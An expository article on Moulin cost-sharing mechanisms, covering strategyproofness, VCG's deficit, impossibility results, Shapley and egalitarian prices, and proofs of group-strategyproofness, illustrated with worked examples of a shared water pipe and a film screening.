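# Moulin mechanisms for cost sharing, and the classical benchmarks for learned mechanisms

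## The cost-sharing problem and its three conflicting aims

A Moulin mechanism is a procedure for deciding who receives a shared service and what each recipient pays. It is named after the economist Hervé Moulin and belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules for group decisions when only the participants know the relevant facts and may have reason to lie about them. The service, such as a water network or an internet broadcast, is typically cheaper to provide to a group than to each person separately. Until the late 2000s, nearly every known mechanism that gave people no reason to lie and roughly recovered its costs was a Moulin mechanism. Researchers who train neural networks to design such rules now use it as a benchmark.

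A community paying for a shared service wants people to report honestly what the service is worth to them, and it wants their payments to cover the cost. It also wants to serve exactly the group whose total value for the service most exceeds the cost of serving them. No mechanism can guarantee all three, so any mechanism has to compromise on at least one.

### The model

*Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) describes the standard set-up. Each person i in a set U has a private value v_i, the most that i would pay for the service. Serving exactly the people in a group S drawn from U has a known cost C(S). Serving nobody costs nothing, and adding people never lowers the cost. The mechanism collects a bid b_i from each person, which may differ from v_i, then chooses a set S to serve and a price p_i for each person. Someone who gets the service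 has utility v_i − p_i, and someone who goes without and pays nothing has utility zero. The model assumes that people care only about their own service and their own money.

Suppose Alice and George live near a water source. A pipe to Alice alone costs $8,000, and a pipe to George alone costs $7,000. A pipe to both costs $9,000, because it can run to George and then on to Alice for another $2,000.

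These costs are submodular, meaning that the cost of adding a person never rises as more people get the service. Connecting George costs 7,000 if Alice has no pipe and only 1,000 if she has one. In symbols, C(T ∪ {i}) − C(T) ≤ C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S) whenever S is contained in T and i is in neither. Costs are always submodular when the network is a fixed tree, where each user's route to the source never changes. If the planner can redraw the cheapest network for each group of users, they generally are not submodular.

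Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, add three rules that most of the later literature keeps in some form. Prices are never negative, so nobody receives money for taking the service. A truthful bidder never ends up worse off than by staying out. Anyone who bids high enough is served, whatever the others bid. Without this last rule, a mechanism that never served anyone would satisfy every truthfulness requirement and balance its budget at zero.

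### Honesty, alone and in groups

A mechanism is strategyproof if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A take-it-or-leave-it price has this property. If George is offered water for 4,000, his bid only determines whether he accepts, and bidding truthfully makes the right choice for him. Charging people whatever they bid is not strategyproof, since George would bid less than the water is worth to him. Strategyproofness is a demanding standard because truthful bidding must be the best choice even for someone who knows everyone else's bids.

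Strategyproofness does not prevent people from gaining by misreporting together. *Beyond Moulin Mechanisms* (Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2008) distinguishes two levels of protection against this. A mechanism is group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that at least one member gains and no member loses. It is weakly group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that every member gains. Suppose George can lower Alice's price by exaggerating his own value, without losing anything himself. This violates group-strategyproofness but is compatible with the weak version, because George gains nothing. If George and Alice can both gain by exaggerating together, the mechanism fails the weak version too. Both definitions assume that coalition members cannot pay each other. If they could, Alice could pay George to exaggerate.

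Fixed prices are group-strategyproof because no one's bid affects the price offered to anyone else. However, they can fail to cover the cost. If the price is 4,500 each and only George accepts, the mechanism collects 4,500 and must pay 7,000 for the pipe.

### Covering the bill and serving the right people

A mechanism is budget-balanced if the payments always add up to the cost of serving those chosen. Charging Alice 5,000 and George 4,000 for the joint pipe balances the budget exactly. Many papers settle for approximate balance, within a stated factor β of at least 1, which they define in one of two ways. Roughgarden and Sundararajan let revenue range from C(S) to β·C(S), so with β = 2 the joint pipe may bring in between 9,000 and 18,000. Mehta and colleagues let revenue range from C(S)/β to C(S), which with the same β allows 4,500 to 9,000. For Moulin mechanisms, rescaling the prices converts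 one guarantee into the other. Papers allow this slack partly because, in many network problems, nobody knows a fast method for finding the cheapest way to serve a group, so the mechanism has to build, and charge for, a solution that is only close to the cheapest.

A mechanism is efficient if it always serves a set S with the greatest welfare, which is the total value that the people in S place on the service minus the cost C(S). Prices don't affect welfare because payments only transfer money. If Alice and George each value water at 10,000, serving both gives welfare of 20,000 − 9,000 = 11,000, compared with 2,000 for Alice alone and 3,000 for George alone. The first-best welfare is therefore 11,000, the most attainable if everyone's true value were known. A mechanism has to reach or approach it using only bids.

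### The VCG mechanism and its deficit

Honesty and efficiency are compatible. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, which takes its name from three economists who developed its parts separately, delivers both. In the version that suits cost sharing, it serves the efficient set according to the bids and charges each person served

p_i = b_i − [w(U) − w(U without i)],

where w(T) is the greatest welfare available from serving only people in T. Each person thus keeps exactly the welfare that his or her presence adds, so the interests of the individual and the group coincide.

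With both values at 10,000, the mechanism connects both houses. George's presence raises welfare by 9,000, from 2,000 to 11,000, so he pays 10,000 − 9,000 = 1,000. Alice's presence raises it by 8,000, from 3,000 to 11,000, so she pays 10,000 − 8,000 = 2,000. The mechanism collects 3,000 towards a pipe that costs 9,000, so someone else must cover the remaining 6,000.

A cleverer pricing rule would not help, as the pipe example shows. With Alice's bid fixed at 10,000, an efficient rule has to connect George whenever he values water at more than 1,000, the amount he adds to the bill. Under a strategyproof rule, the price George pays when connected cannot depend on his own bid, or he would choose whichever bid got him water at the lowest price. He therefore pays the same price whether his value is 10,000 or 1,001. If that price were above 1,000, he would lose by taking part whenever his value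 was between 1,000 and the price, so he can be charged at most 1,000. By the same reasoning, Alice can be charged at most 2,000. Any strategyproof and efficient rule that people join willingly will therefore collect at most 3,000 here.

Moulin and Shenker prove more generally that, under their ground rules and for any submodular cost, every strategyproof and efficient mechanism leaves each person exactly as well off as this version of VCG does, so a designer who insists on efficiency has no freedom in setting prices. They also calculate the largest deficit this version of VCG can run. For n people, it is the sum, over each person, of the cost of serving everyone else, minus (n − 1) times the cost of serving everyone. For the pipe, that is 15,000 − 9,000 = 6,000, so the example above has the largest possible deficit.

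With more people, the revenue can fall to zero. Suppose twelve neighbours each value a connection at 1,000, and a single pipe costing 9,000 can serve them all. The pipe would be worth building even without any one neighbour, so each adds only their own 1,000 to welfare and pays nothing.

VCG is also open to collusion. Suppose that Alice and George each value water at 5,000. The joint pipe is just worth building, and under truthful bids each pays 4,000. If George bids 7,000 instead, his own price stays at 4,000 while Alice's drops to 2,000. If both bid 10,000, George pays 1,000 and Alice 2,000, so both gain and the deficit grows from 1,000 to 6,000. The mechanism is therefore not even weakly group-strategyproof. Collusion can also lead to a pipe being built when it costs more than it is worth. If each values water at only 3,000, they can still both gain by bidding 10,000. They must trust each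 other, though, because if George exaggerates and Alice does not, he pays 6,000 for water worth 3,000 to him. Moulin and Shenker give a similar three-user example, in which the lie benefits every user and the funder takes the loss.

### The impossibility results

The usual citation for the conflict is Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*. Their setting differs slightly from the pipe. A community decides whether to undertake a public project that costs nothing to build but that some people want and others dislike, and the planner wants to go ahead only if their values sum to at least zero. Balance here means that the payments between people sum to zero. Green and Laffont had already shown that the only truthful and efficient mechanisms are Groves mechanisms, in which each person receives the total of the others' reported values if the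 project goes ahead, plus some amount that does not depend on that person's own report. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont note that no choice of these extra amounts makes the payments sum to zero in every case, and credit the proof to a companion paper by Green and Laffont. Unlike the argument about George's price, this result holds even if people are not free to stay out.

The result still holds in cost sharing, where a value is a single non-negative number rather than an arbitrary preference. The main step is Holmstrom's (1979) proof that the Groves schemes remain the only truthful and efficient ones on any "smoothly connected" domain, one in which any set of preferences can change gradually into any other without leaving the domain. Willingness to pay for water forms such a domain. In the published version of their paper, *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, Moulin and Shenker (2001)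 state directly that, for services like the pipe, no strategyproof mechanism can both be efficient and cover its cost exactly.

The second standard citation is a 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts. *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, by Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, summarises it as saying that any rule that can be made truthful through payments must be a weighted form of VCG, one that maximises a weighted sum of people's values. The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes and no restriction on how people may value them, as Dobzinski and Nisan explain in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*. Cost sharing violates the second condition, since George cannot place a value on Alice's water. That restriction allows truthful rules outside the VCG family, including Moulin's. Roughgarden and Sundararajan cite both the 1976 and 1979 papers for the claim that no mechanism meets all three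 aims even in very simple cost-sharing problems, but for something like the pipe, the claim seems to rest mainly on the 1976 line of argument.

Green and colleagues studied the "pivotal" mechanism, a Groves scheme that taxes only the people whose reports change the decision. They found that when values are independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the expected total tax grows only with the square root of the population, so the imbalance per person approaches zero as the group grows. Little of this carries over to a service that costs money. A pivotal mechanism adapted to share costs never runs a deficit, but Moulin and Shenker note that it can leave people worse off than if they had stayed out. The version that avoids this problem collected nothing from the twelve neighbours.

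### Which aim to give up

VCG guarantees honesty and efficiency but not budget balance. A Moulin mechanism gives up efficiency to guarantee honesty and budget balance. It offers people prices that add up to the cost, and whenever someone refuses, it raises the prices for those who remain.

Suppose the prices for the joint pipe are 5,000 for Alice and 4,000 for George, and that Alice values water at 10,000 and George at 3,000. George refuses, and Alice pays the full 8,000 cost of a pipe of her own. The budget balances, but welfare is only 2,000. Connecting George as well would have added 1,000 to the cost and 3,000 in value, raising welfare to 4,000.

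Moulin and Shenker think it is usually better to give up efficiency than budget balance. Their budget-balanced mechanisms are group-strategyproof, whereas VCG is very vulnerable to coalitions, and they let the designer choose among many ways of dividing the cost. Also, when users produce the service themselves and have no outside funder, their payments must cover its cost. The comparison is less clear if we consider only the size of the welfare loss and the deficit. With the 5,000 and 4,000 split, the pipe mechanism can lose at most 3,000 in welfare, half of VCG's worst deficit. For groups of two or three, the best budget-balanced mechanism of this kind always has a worst-case welfare loss smaller than VCG's worst deficit, but in larger groups either can be bigger.

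There is, however, a computational argument for VCG. In *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions*, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker compared the messages needed to run VCG and budget-balanced mechanisms on a network that delivers one broadcast to many receivers. VCG needed two messages over each link. For the leading budget-balanced alternative, they found evidence, in a restricted model of computation, that the total number of messages grows with the square of the network's size. They concluded that only VCG was practical for very large audiences. This is a serious argument for VCG where a public body can fund the shortfall and collusion is unlikely.

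### Two families with Moulin's name

Moulin introduced the cost-sharing mechanisms in *Incremental cost sharing* (1999). His name is also used for an older family, the median rules, from a paper he published in 1980. Median rules choose a point on a line, such as the site for a library on a street, based on the points people say they would like best. They involve no payments, so they have no budget to balance. The main similarity between the two families is their resistance to misreporting. Papers on both also use the phrase "social cost", which means the cost incurred plus the value lost by those not served in cost sharing, and the average distance from people to the nearest facility in location problems.

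## How a Moulin mechanism sets prices and chooses whom to serve

A Moulin mechanism works from a price list that the designer draws up before anyone bids. Since nobody yet knows who will accept, the list needs a price for each member of every group that might get the service. Economists call this list a cost-sharing method and write χ(i, S) for the price person i pays when exactly the people in S get the service. For the pipe, the list has four entries: Alice's price on her own, George's price on his own, and a price for each of them when both have water. Four people need 32 entries, and the number more than doubles with each further person, so in practice designers use a formula to set the prices.

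The prices depend on the costs and on who is in the group, but never on the bids. They must be budget-balanced, meaning that the prices within any group S add up to C(S). They must also be cross-monotonic, meaning that nobody's price rises when more people join the group, so χ(i, T) ≤ χ(i, S) whenever S is contained in T and i belongs to S. When someone leaves, the prices of those who stay therefore rise or remain the same. Tazari observes in a survey, *Cross-Monotonic Cost-Sharing Schemes for Combinatorial Optimization Games*, that cross-monotonicity gives existing users a reason to promote the service to others.

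### The algorithm

Given a price list, the mechanism runs as follows.

1. Collect a bid b_i from each person, and let S be the whole group.
2. Offer each person i in S the price χ(i, S).
3. If anyone's bid is below the price, remove that person from S and return to step 2.
4. Once everyone left in S accepts, serve S and charge the current prices.

With sealed bids, a computer can run the whole procedure at once by comparing bids with prices. The organiser could also run it live, as an auction in which prices rise and people accept or refuse each offer. Every round except the last removes at least one person, so a group of n people needs at most n rounds. The people served pay only the prices from the last round.

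### A project costing 60

Suppose a film screening costs 60 to put on, however many people attend, and the organisers can keep out anyone who does not pay. This is an excludable public project. The simplest pricing method splits the 60 equally among those who attend, which gives the equal-share mechanism. Each person's price falls as the group grows, so the method is cross-monotonic.

Ana values the screening at 40, Ben at 25, Cara at 22 and Dev at 10, and all four bid truthfully. The mechanism first offers each a price of 15, and Dev refuses. Splitting the cost three ways raises the price to 20, which Ana, Ben and Cara all accept. The mechanism stops there and collects 60, the full cost of the screening.

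Welfare is 87 − 60 = 27. Serving Dev as well would add no cost and raise welfare to 37, so serving all four is efficient. Charging Dev only the 10 he bid would keep him in, but the mechanism would no longer be strategyproof.

The loss can be much larger. If Cara values the screening at 18 instead of 22, Dev refuses 15 as before, but Cara now refuses 20. That raises the price to 30, which Ben refuses, and Ana then refuses to pay the full 60. Nobody attends, although the four together value the screening at 93.

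With equal shares, we can find the outcome quickly by ranking the bids from highest to lowest and multiplying each by its rank. The mechanism serves everyone down to the last bidder whose product is at least 60. In the original example the products are 40, 50, 66 and 40, so three people attend. When Cara's value drops to 18, the third product falls to 54, and no product reaches 60. If the other bids stay the same, nobody sees the film unless Cara bids at least 20.

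### Why the order of removal does not matter

When several people refuse in the same round, Roughgarden and Sundararajan's version removes one of them and recalculates the prices, while Moulin and Shenker's version removes all of them at once. Both versions end with the same group.

A group is acceptable if every member's bid is at least their price in that group. If two groups A and B are acceptable, so is the group formed by merging them. Each member i of A bids at least χ(i, A), and by cross-monotonicity i's price in the merged group is no higher. The same holds for members of B. Merging all the acceptable groups therefore gives the largest acceptable group, M, which contains every other. If no nonempty group is acceptable, M is empty.

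The algorithm always stops at M. It starts with everyone, so S initially contains M. As long as S contains M, each member of M faces a price no higher than the one they would accept in M, so the algorithm never removes a member of M. When it stops, everyone left accepts, so the remaining group is acceptable and lies inside M. Since this group also contains M, it must be M. *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* (2010) applies the same merging argument more generally, using the lowest price a person could face instead of a fixed price.

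In the screening example, suppose Ana's value were 70. Ana alone would then be an acceptable group, since she would be willing to pay the full 60. The mechanism would still serve the larger group of Ana, Ben and Cara, in which she pays only 20.

The argument fails if prices can rise when people join. Suppose that heating one flat costs 5, but heating two costs 16 because it requires a much bigger boiler. A tenant pays 5 if heated alone and 8 if both tenants have heating, and each values heating at 6. Each would therefore accept the price for one flat but refuse the price when both are heated. If the mechanism removes both tenants at once, nobody gets heating. If it removes one at a time, whichever tenant it considers second gets heating for 5. Either tenant could also gain by bidding 8, because the other would be removed and the price would fall to 5.

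M can also be understood as an equilibrium of a game with no mechanism, in which people decide for themselves whether to come to the screening and split the cost with whoever else comes. Ana, Ben and Cara will each come and pay 20 if they expect one another, but they will all stay at home if each expects to be alone and have to pay 60. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own decision. Moulin and Shenker point out that M is the best equilibrium for everyone involved. The mechanism guarantees that people reach it, whereas people deciding separately might end up with no screening.

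### Covering the cost

The mechanism balances its budget because it charges each member i of the final group S the price χ(i, S), and these prices add up to the group's cost C(S). If the prices are only approximately balanced, the mechanism is too, with the same factor β. The designer has to balance the prices even for groups that seem unlikely, because any round could be the last.

Rescaling the prices can change who accepts. If the organisers of the screening add a 20% margin, Dev refuses the first price of 18, Cara then refuses 24, Ben refuses 36 and Ana refuses 72, so nobody attends. If the organisers instead set prices to recover only two-thirds of the cost, the first price is 10, all four accept, and the organisers collect 40.

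Budget balance and cross-monotonicity together also ensure that no part of the served group pays more than it would cost to serve that part alone. Let T be a subset of the served group S. If only T were served, each member of T would pay at least as much as now, and their payments would total C(T). Their current payments therefore total at most C(T), so they could not save money by arranging their own service. Economists say such prices are in the core. Prices can be in the core without being cross-monotonic, as Immorlica (2005) notes in *Computing with Strategic Agents*. One example is the nucleolus, a rule that divides a cost so that the group with the strongest complaint has as little to complain about as possible.

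Budget balance can also limit how often people use a resource when they pay in credits instead of money. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider a resource such as a telescope, which can run in only some periods but produces data that many research groups can share. If it can run in 40 periods out of 100, their scheme gives the groups 40 credits in total and sets the cost of running it at one credit per period. In each period, the groups bid credits in a mechanism such as Moulin and Shenker's. Since the payments always cover the cost, each use removes at least one credit from circulation, so the telescope runs in at most 40 periods.

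However, groups can no longer simply bid what the data is worth to them. A lone group that values each period at less than half a credit would never get the telescope by bidding truthfully, and its unused credits would be worthless at the end. Onyeze and colleagues therefore study strategies in which each group bids its values multiplied by a constant, chosen so that its credits last until the final period.

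### Shapley prices

Equal shares suit a screening, where no one person adds more to the cost than another, but they are harder to justify when some people are more expensive to serve. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, bases each person's price on the cost he or she adds. If the members of a group joined one at a time, each could pay the amount he or she added to the bill. These amounts depend on the order in which people join, so the Shapley value averages them over every possible order.

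Alice and George can join the pipe in two orders. If Alice joins first, she adds 8,000 to the cost and George adds 1,000. If George joins first, he adds 7,000 and Alice adds 2,000. Alice's price is therefore (8,000 + 2,000)/2 = 5,000, and George's is (1,000 + 7,000)/2 = 4,000. These add up to the 9,000 cost of the joint pipe. Alone, Alice would pay 8,000 and George 7,000. Each pays 3,000 less when both have water, so the prices are cross-monotonic.

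The general formula is

χ(i, S) = Σ [ |T|! (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|! ] × [ C(T ∪ {i}) − C(T) ],

where the sum runs over every group T, including the empty one, that can be formed from the members of S other than i. The second bracket is the cost that i adds to T. The first is the fraction of orders in which the people in T, and nobody else, come before i.

The equal-share mechanism is a special case. At the screening, whoever joins first adds 60 to the cost, and everyone after them adds nothing. Each of k people comes first in 1/k of the orders, so each pays 60/k.

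On a fixed network tree, Shapley prices split the cost of each link equally among the people who use it, as Roughgarden and Sundararajan explain. If Alice's water always had to pass George's house, even when he was not connected, they would split the 7,000 cost of the pipe to his house and Alice alone would pay for the 2,000 extension, so she would pay 5,500 and he would pay 3,500. For costs without this structure, Shapley prices can take a lot of computation. In a group of 20, the formula for a single person's price has 524,288 terms.

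Shapley prices are cross-monotonic whenever the cost is submodular. To prove this, we can fix an order of all potential users and charge each person in S the amount they add to the cost of serving the members of S who come earlier. When new people join S, the group ahead of person i either grows or stays the same. Because the cost is submodular, the amount i adds then falls or stays the same, so the prices from this order are cross-monotonic. They are also budget-balanced, because they sum to C(S). Shapley prices are the average of these prices over all orders, and averaging preserves both properties.

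The heating example shows how the proof can fail. The first flat adds 5 to the bill and the second adds 11, so the cost is not submodular. Averaging the two orders gives each tenant a Shapley price of 8, which is more than either would pay alone.

### Egalitarian and fixed-order prices

The egalitarian method, which Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray proposed in 1989, makes prices as equal as possible while keeping them in the core. One way to calculate them is to raise everyone's price from zero at the same speed. When a group's prices add up to the cost of serving that group alone, they stop rising, while everyone else's continue. For the pipe, both prices stop at 4,500, when they cover the joint cost. If George could get his own pipe for 3,000, his price would stop there, and Alice's would continue to 6,000. Tazari credits Moulin and Shenker with showing that this method is also cross-monotonic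 for any submodular cost.

A designer can also skip the averaging and charge people in a single fixed order, a method Moulin calls incremental cost sharing. The first person pays the cost of being served alone, and each later person pays only the cost he or she adds. Moulin and Shenker suggest this method when people have unequal claims on the service, perhaps because of seniority, in which case the person with the strongest claim goes last and pays least.

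No budget-balanced, cross-monotonic method could charge the most senior person less. When she joins, the others' prices cannot rise, so together they pay at most what it would cost to serve them without her. She must cover the rest, which is at least the amount she adds to the total cost. If she pays exactly that amount, the same reasoning gives the lowest possible price for the next most senior person, and so on down the ranking. A strict ranking of claims therefore determines every price.

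The methods differ widely in what they charge Alice and George when both have water.

| Method | Alice pays | George pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Egalitarian | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Fixed order, Alice first | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed order, George first | 2,000 | 7,000 |

Any split of the 9,000 would be cross-monotonic as long as Alice paid no more than 8,000 and George no more than 7,000.

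The choice of method can determine who gets water. If Alice values water at 4,800 and George at 4,600, both accept the egalitarian prices. Under Shapley prices, Alice refuses to pay 5,000, George then refuses to pay 7,000, and neither gets a pipe. If their values are 5,200 and 4,100, both get pipes under the Shapley prices and neither does under the egalitarian prices. If Alice's value is 8,500 and George's is 1,500, both get pipes only under the order that charges Alice first. Serving both is efficient in all three cases, but none of the four price lists leads to that outcome every time.

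Under a fixed order, the first person left in the order has to pay the screening's full cost of 60, and the rest pay nothing. With values of 40, 25, 22 and 10, each person refuses in turn and the screening doesn't happen, although equal shares would have served three of them. But if Ana came first and valued the screening at 70, she would pay for it and everyone would attend, including Dev, whom equal shares would still exclude.

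### Where the mechanism came from

Several of Moulin's papers from the 1990s address closely related problems and have similar names. *Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) studies people who choose how much to take from a shared facility whose costs rise faster as output grows. Suppose the first 10 units of water cost 1 each and any further units cost 3 each. One farmer wants 4 units and another wants 10, so the total cost is 22. If both wanted 4 units, the total would be 8, so the first farmer pays half of that, or 4. The second farmer pays the remaining 18. The first farmer would still pay 4 even if the second wanted 100 units.

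The serial cost sharing formula protects people from the cost of others' heavy use. In a Moulin mechanism, by contrast, each person either gets the service or does not, and having more users never raises anyone's price. The two get confused because papers on public projects also use the name "serial cost sharing" for the equal-share mechanism.

That usage goes back to Moulin (1994). *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public Goods* applied a similar idea to goods that many people can use at once. Each person reports how much of the good they want. If no one can be excluded, one safe rule is to produce only the smallest amount requested and divide its cost equally. If exclusion is possible, people who want more can have more, and those who asked for less neither use the extra nor pay for it. Moulin found that everyone prefers the version with exclusion. When the project comes in only one size,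 that version splits the cost equally among those who take part.

The general mechanism grew out of Moulin's work on charging users in a fixed order, which he first circulated as a Duke University working paper (Moulin 1995). The published version (1999) considered users who might each want several units of a service. It showed that, for submodular costs, charging in a fixed order is almost the only method that stops coalitions from gaining by misreporting. However, many other methods, including the Shapley value, also work when each user either receives the service or does not. Moulin and Shenker (2001) studied this case and singled out the Shapley mechanism because it has the smallest worst-case welfare loss of all the mechanisms in this family.

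## Why neither individuals nor coalitions gain by misreporting

In a Moulin mechanism, a bid only determines how long the bidder keeps accepting offers. Because the prices are cross-monotonic, the offers to those who remain never fall as others drop out. Someone who accepts an offer above their value will therefore not get a lower one later. Someone who refuses an offer in the hope of a better one loses the service, since the mechanism never lets anyone back in.

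The film screening costs 60, split equally among those who attend, and Ana, Ben and Dev bid 40, 25 and 10. With those bids fixed, Cara is offered a price of 15 and then, if she accepts, 20 once Dev has left. She therefore attends and pays 20 if she bids at least 20, and otherwise stays at home and pays nothing. She values the screening at 22, so she prefers to attend, and bidding 22 achieves this. If she valued it at 18, she would prefer to stay at home, and bidding 18 would achieve that.

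Under the usual ground rules, a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when each person faces a threshold set by the others' bids, gets the service at that price if they bid more, and doesn't get it if they bid less. Schoppmann (2009) calls this the threshold property in *Collusion-Resistant Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*. The property doesn't specify what happens to someone who bids exactly the threshold, which matters a great deal for coalitions.

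### The proof for coalitions

Although Cara cannot change her own threshold, other people can. If Ben bid only 15, her threshold would rise from 20 to 30. But in a Moulin mechanism, friends cannot coordinate their bids to lower one another's prices without making at least one of them worse off.

Let S be the group served when everyone bids truthfully, and let S′ be the group served when a coalition changes its bids and everyone else still bids truthfully.

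Suppose first that S′ includes someone who is not in S. That person must have dropped out of the truthful run. Let j be the first member of S′ to drop out of that run, or any one of them if several left in the same round, and let R be the group that was receiving offers at that moment. No member of S′ had left before then, so R contains all of S′. Therefore

v_j < χ(j, R) ≤ χ(j, S′).

The first inequality holds because j refused the offer, and the second follows from cross-monotonicity. So after the lie, j pays more than j values the service. This never happens to a truthful bidder, so j must belong to the coalition. In the truthful run, j neither received the service nor paid anything, so the lie leaves j worse off.

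If everyone in S′ is also in S, nobody gains. Those in S′ pay at least as much as they would have under truthful bidding, because the group is the same or smaller. The other members of S miss out on a service they could have had for no more than it was worth to them.

Every joint lie therefore either hurts a member of the coalition or helps none of them, so the mechanism is group-strategyproof. The proof also shows that a lie that hurts no member of the coalition cannot help an outsider, which is slightly more than the definition requires.

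Dev could help the others at the screening by bidding 15. All four would then attend and pay 15 each. Ana, Ben and Cara would each save 5, but Dev, who is person j in the proof, would pay 15 for something he values at 10.

Moulin and Shenker use the same step about the first person to drop out. Schoppmann's shorter proof relies on the fact that a Moulin mechanism serves the largest acceptable group. If no coalition member loses, everyone in S′ pays at most their true value, so S′ is acceptable at the true values. S, the largest acceptable group, therefore contains S′, and nobody's price can have fallen.

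### Payments within a coalition

The proof does not cover coalitions whose members can pay each other. Suppose Cara values the screening at 18, so truthful bidding leads to no screening. If she bids 20 instead, she, Ana and Ben attend and pay 20 each. Cara loses 2, Ben gains 5 and Ana gains 20. Ana could pay Cara 3 to do this, and all three would be better off. In this case, the bribe would raise welfare from 0 to 23.

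Protecting against such payments would rule out nearly every useful mechanism. Schoppmann notes that, by James Schummer's result on bribery, each person's utility would have to be completely independent of what others do. Fixed prices have that property, but the prices in a Moulin mechanism change with the number of people who accept.

Guarding only against small coalitions doesn't give a designer more freedom either. Schoppmann proved that if prices depend only on who gets the service, any mechanism that resists coalitions of two resists coalitions of every size.

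### People who are indifferent

A person whose value equals the price offered is equally well off with or without the service. Moulin mechanisms always serve such people, because they remove only those whose bids are strictly below the price.

Suppose Cara values the screening at exactly 20. Under the standard rule, she attends with Ana and Ben, and each pays 20. If the mechanism excluded her instead, Ben and then Ana would drop out too. Cara could prevent this by bidding 21. She would be no better or worse off, but Ana would gain 20 and Ben would gain 5, so the mechanism would no longer be group-strategyproof.

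This rule makes the first inequality in the proof strict. If the mechanism also removed indifferent people, we would know only that v_j ≤ χ(j, S′), so j might join the misreport without losing anything. But j still could not gain from it, so the mechanism would remain weakly group-strategyproof.

Emmanouil Pountourakis and Angelina Vidali point out in *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* that ties rarely matter for strategyproofness alone. They matter for group-strategyproofness because the definition assumes that people will lie to help others whenever lying leaves them no worse off. An indifferent person can help others by bidding too high or too low.

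### The contrast with VCG

Under VCG, even people who are not indifferent can help others without losing anything themselves. Moulin and Shenker show that someone who already gets the service can always raise their bid without changing their own price or the group served. The higher bid never hurts any other user and sometimes lowers another user's price, as when George's exaggerated bid made Alice's water cheaper. In a Moulin mechanism, raising an accepted bid changes nothing, because the price list does not depend on bids.

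Moulin and Shenker's three-user example also shows how the two mechanisms respond to the same lie. It costs 3 to serve one person, 5 to serve two and 6 to serve three. One person values the service at 4, and the other two value it at 1.2 each. When everyone bids truthfully, VCG serves only the first person, who pays 3. A Moulin mechanism that splits the cost equally does the same, because the other two refuse the opening price of 2.

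If those two each bid 4, VCG serves all three people and charges them 1 each. Each liar gains 0.2, the first person saves 2, and someone else must cover the deficit of 3. Under the Moulin mechanism, all three pay 2 each, so each liar loses 0.8.

### What fails when prices rise as people join

The proof used cross-monotonicity in both cases, and without it even a single person may gain by misreporting. Suppose two stallholders, Elsa and Finn, want electricity at a market. Powering one stall costs 3, but powering both costs 10 because it needs a larger generator. Under an equal split, each would pay 3 if only their stall had power and 5 if both did. Elsa values power at 4 and Finn at 4.5.

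As with the two heated flats, a player can gain by lying under the usual algorithm. Elsa and Finn both refuse a price of 5, so if the algorithm removes them together, neither gets power. If Elsa pretends to accept 5, only Finn leaves, her price falls to 3, and she gains 1. The lie is risky, because if both lie, both pay more for power than it is worth to them, but the algorithm is still not strategyproof.

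Choosing the winners in some other way would not help. At these values, no mechanism with this price list can serve both people without charging them more than they are willing to pay, so at least one is left without power. That person could bid high enough to guarantee service. The other would still be unwilling to pay 5, so the person who overbid would be served alone and pay 3.

Suppose the 10 is divided differently, so that Elsa pays 2 and Finn pays 8 when both have power, and each still pays 3 alone. Elsa's price now falls when Finn joins, but his rises when she joins. Suppose also that Elsa values power at 2.5 and Finn values it at 5. She won't pay 3 to have power alone, and he won't pay 8 when both have it, so the mechanism must serve either Finn alone or nobody.

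Serving Finn alone when Elsa values power at 2.5 and he values it at 5 would break strategyproofness. If he valued power at 20 and bid truthfully, he would get it, but Elsa would also get it for 2, because otherwise she could gain by bidding higher. Finn would then pay 8, so he would gain by bidding 5 and getting power alone for 3. The mechanism must therefore serve nobody when the values are 2.5 and 5. But then the two can form a successful coalition in which Elsa declines to take part, which leaves her no worse off, and Finn gets power for 3.

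The same reasoning excludes every division of the 10 except the two in which one stallholder always pays 3 and the other pays 3 alone but 7 when both have power. Suppose Elsa is the one who always pays 3. The mechanism can offer her power at 3 first, then offer it to Finn at 7 if she accepts or at 3 if she refuses. Finn's bid never affects Elsa, and Elsa can lower his price only by giving up power she wants at 3. The mechanism is group-strategyproof and balances its budget, but it isn't a Moulin mechanism, because Finn's price rises when Elsa joins.

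This mechanism has to handle ties in the opposite way from the screening. If Elsa values power at exactly 3, the mechanism must exclude her. Otherwise she could decline without losing anything and save Finn 4. An indifferent person should get the service when their presence makes it cheaper for others and go without when it makes it more expensive.

### When only Moulin mechanisms will do

The generator example shows that group-strategyproofness does not always require cross-monotonic prices. Moulin proved that they are essentially necessary when costs are submodular and the budget must balance exactly. Under these conditions, every group-strategyproof mechanism that satisfies three side conditions has a corresponding Moulin mechanism that gives each person the same utility, whatever people's values are. The two mechanisms may still treat indifferent people differently.

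The side conditions are Moulin and Shenker's three requirements: the mechanism never pays participants, no one who bids truthfully loses by taking part, and anyone who bids high enough is served. The first two together imply that people who aren't served neither pay nor receive money.

Without these conditions, the theorem is false. For example, a planner could connect Alice and George to the water supply and charge each of them 4,500, whatever they bid. No coalition could gain by misreporting, and the budget would balance. But George would have to pay 4,500 even if water were worth only 1,000 to him.

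For two people, the theorem follows from the reasoning about the generator. If Finn's price rises when Elsa joins, Elsa must pay the same with him as without him. With a balanced budget, each pays their full cost when served alone, so together they would pay more than the sum of their separate costs. Under submodular costs, serving both never costs more than that sum, so they would pay more than the cost of serving them, which a balanced budget rules out. Neither price can therefore rise when the other person joins. Larger groups require a longer argument.

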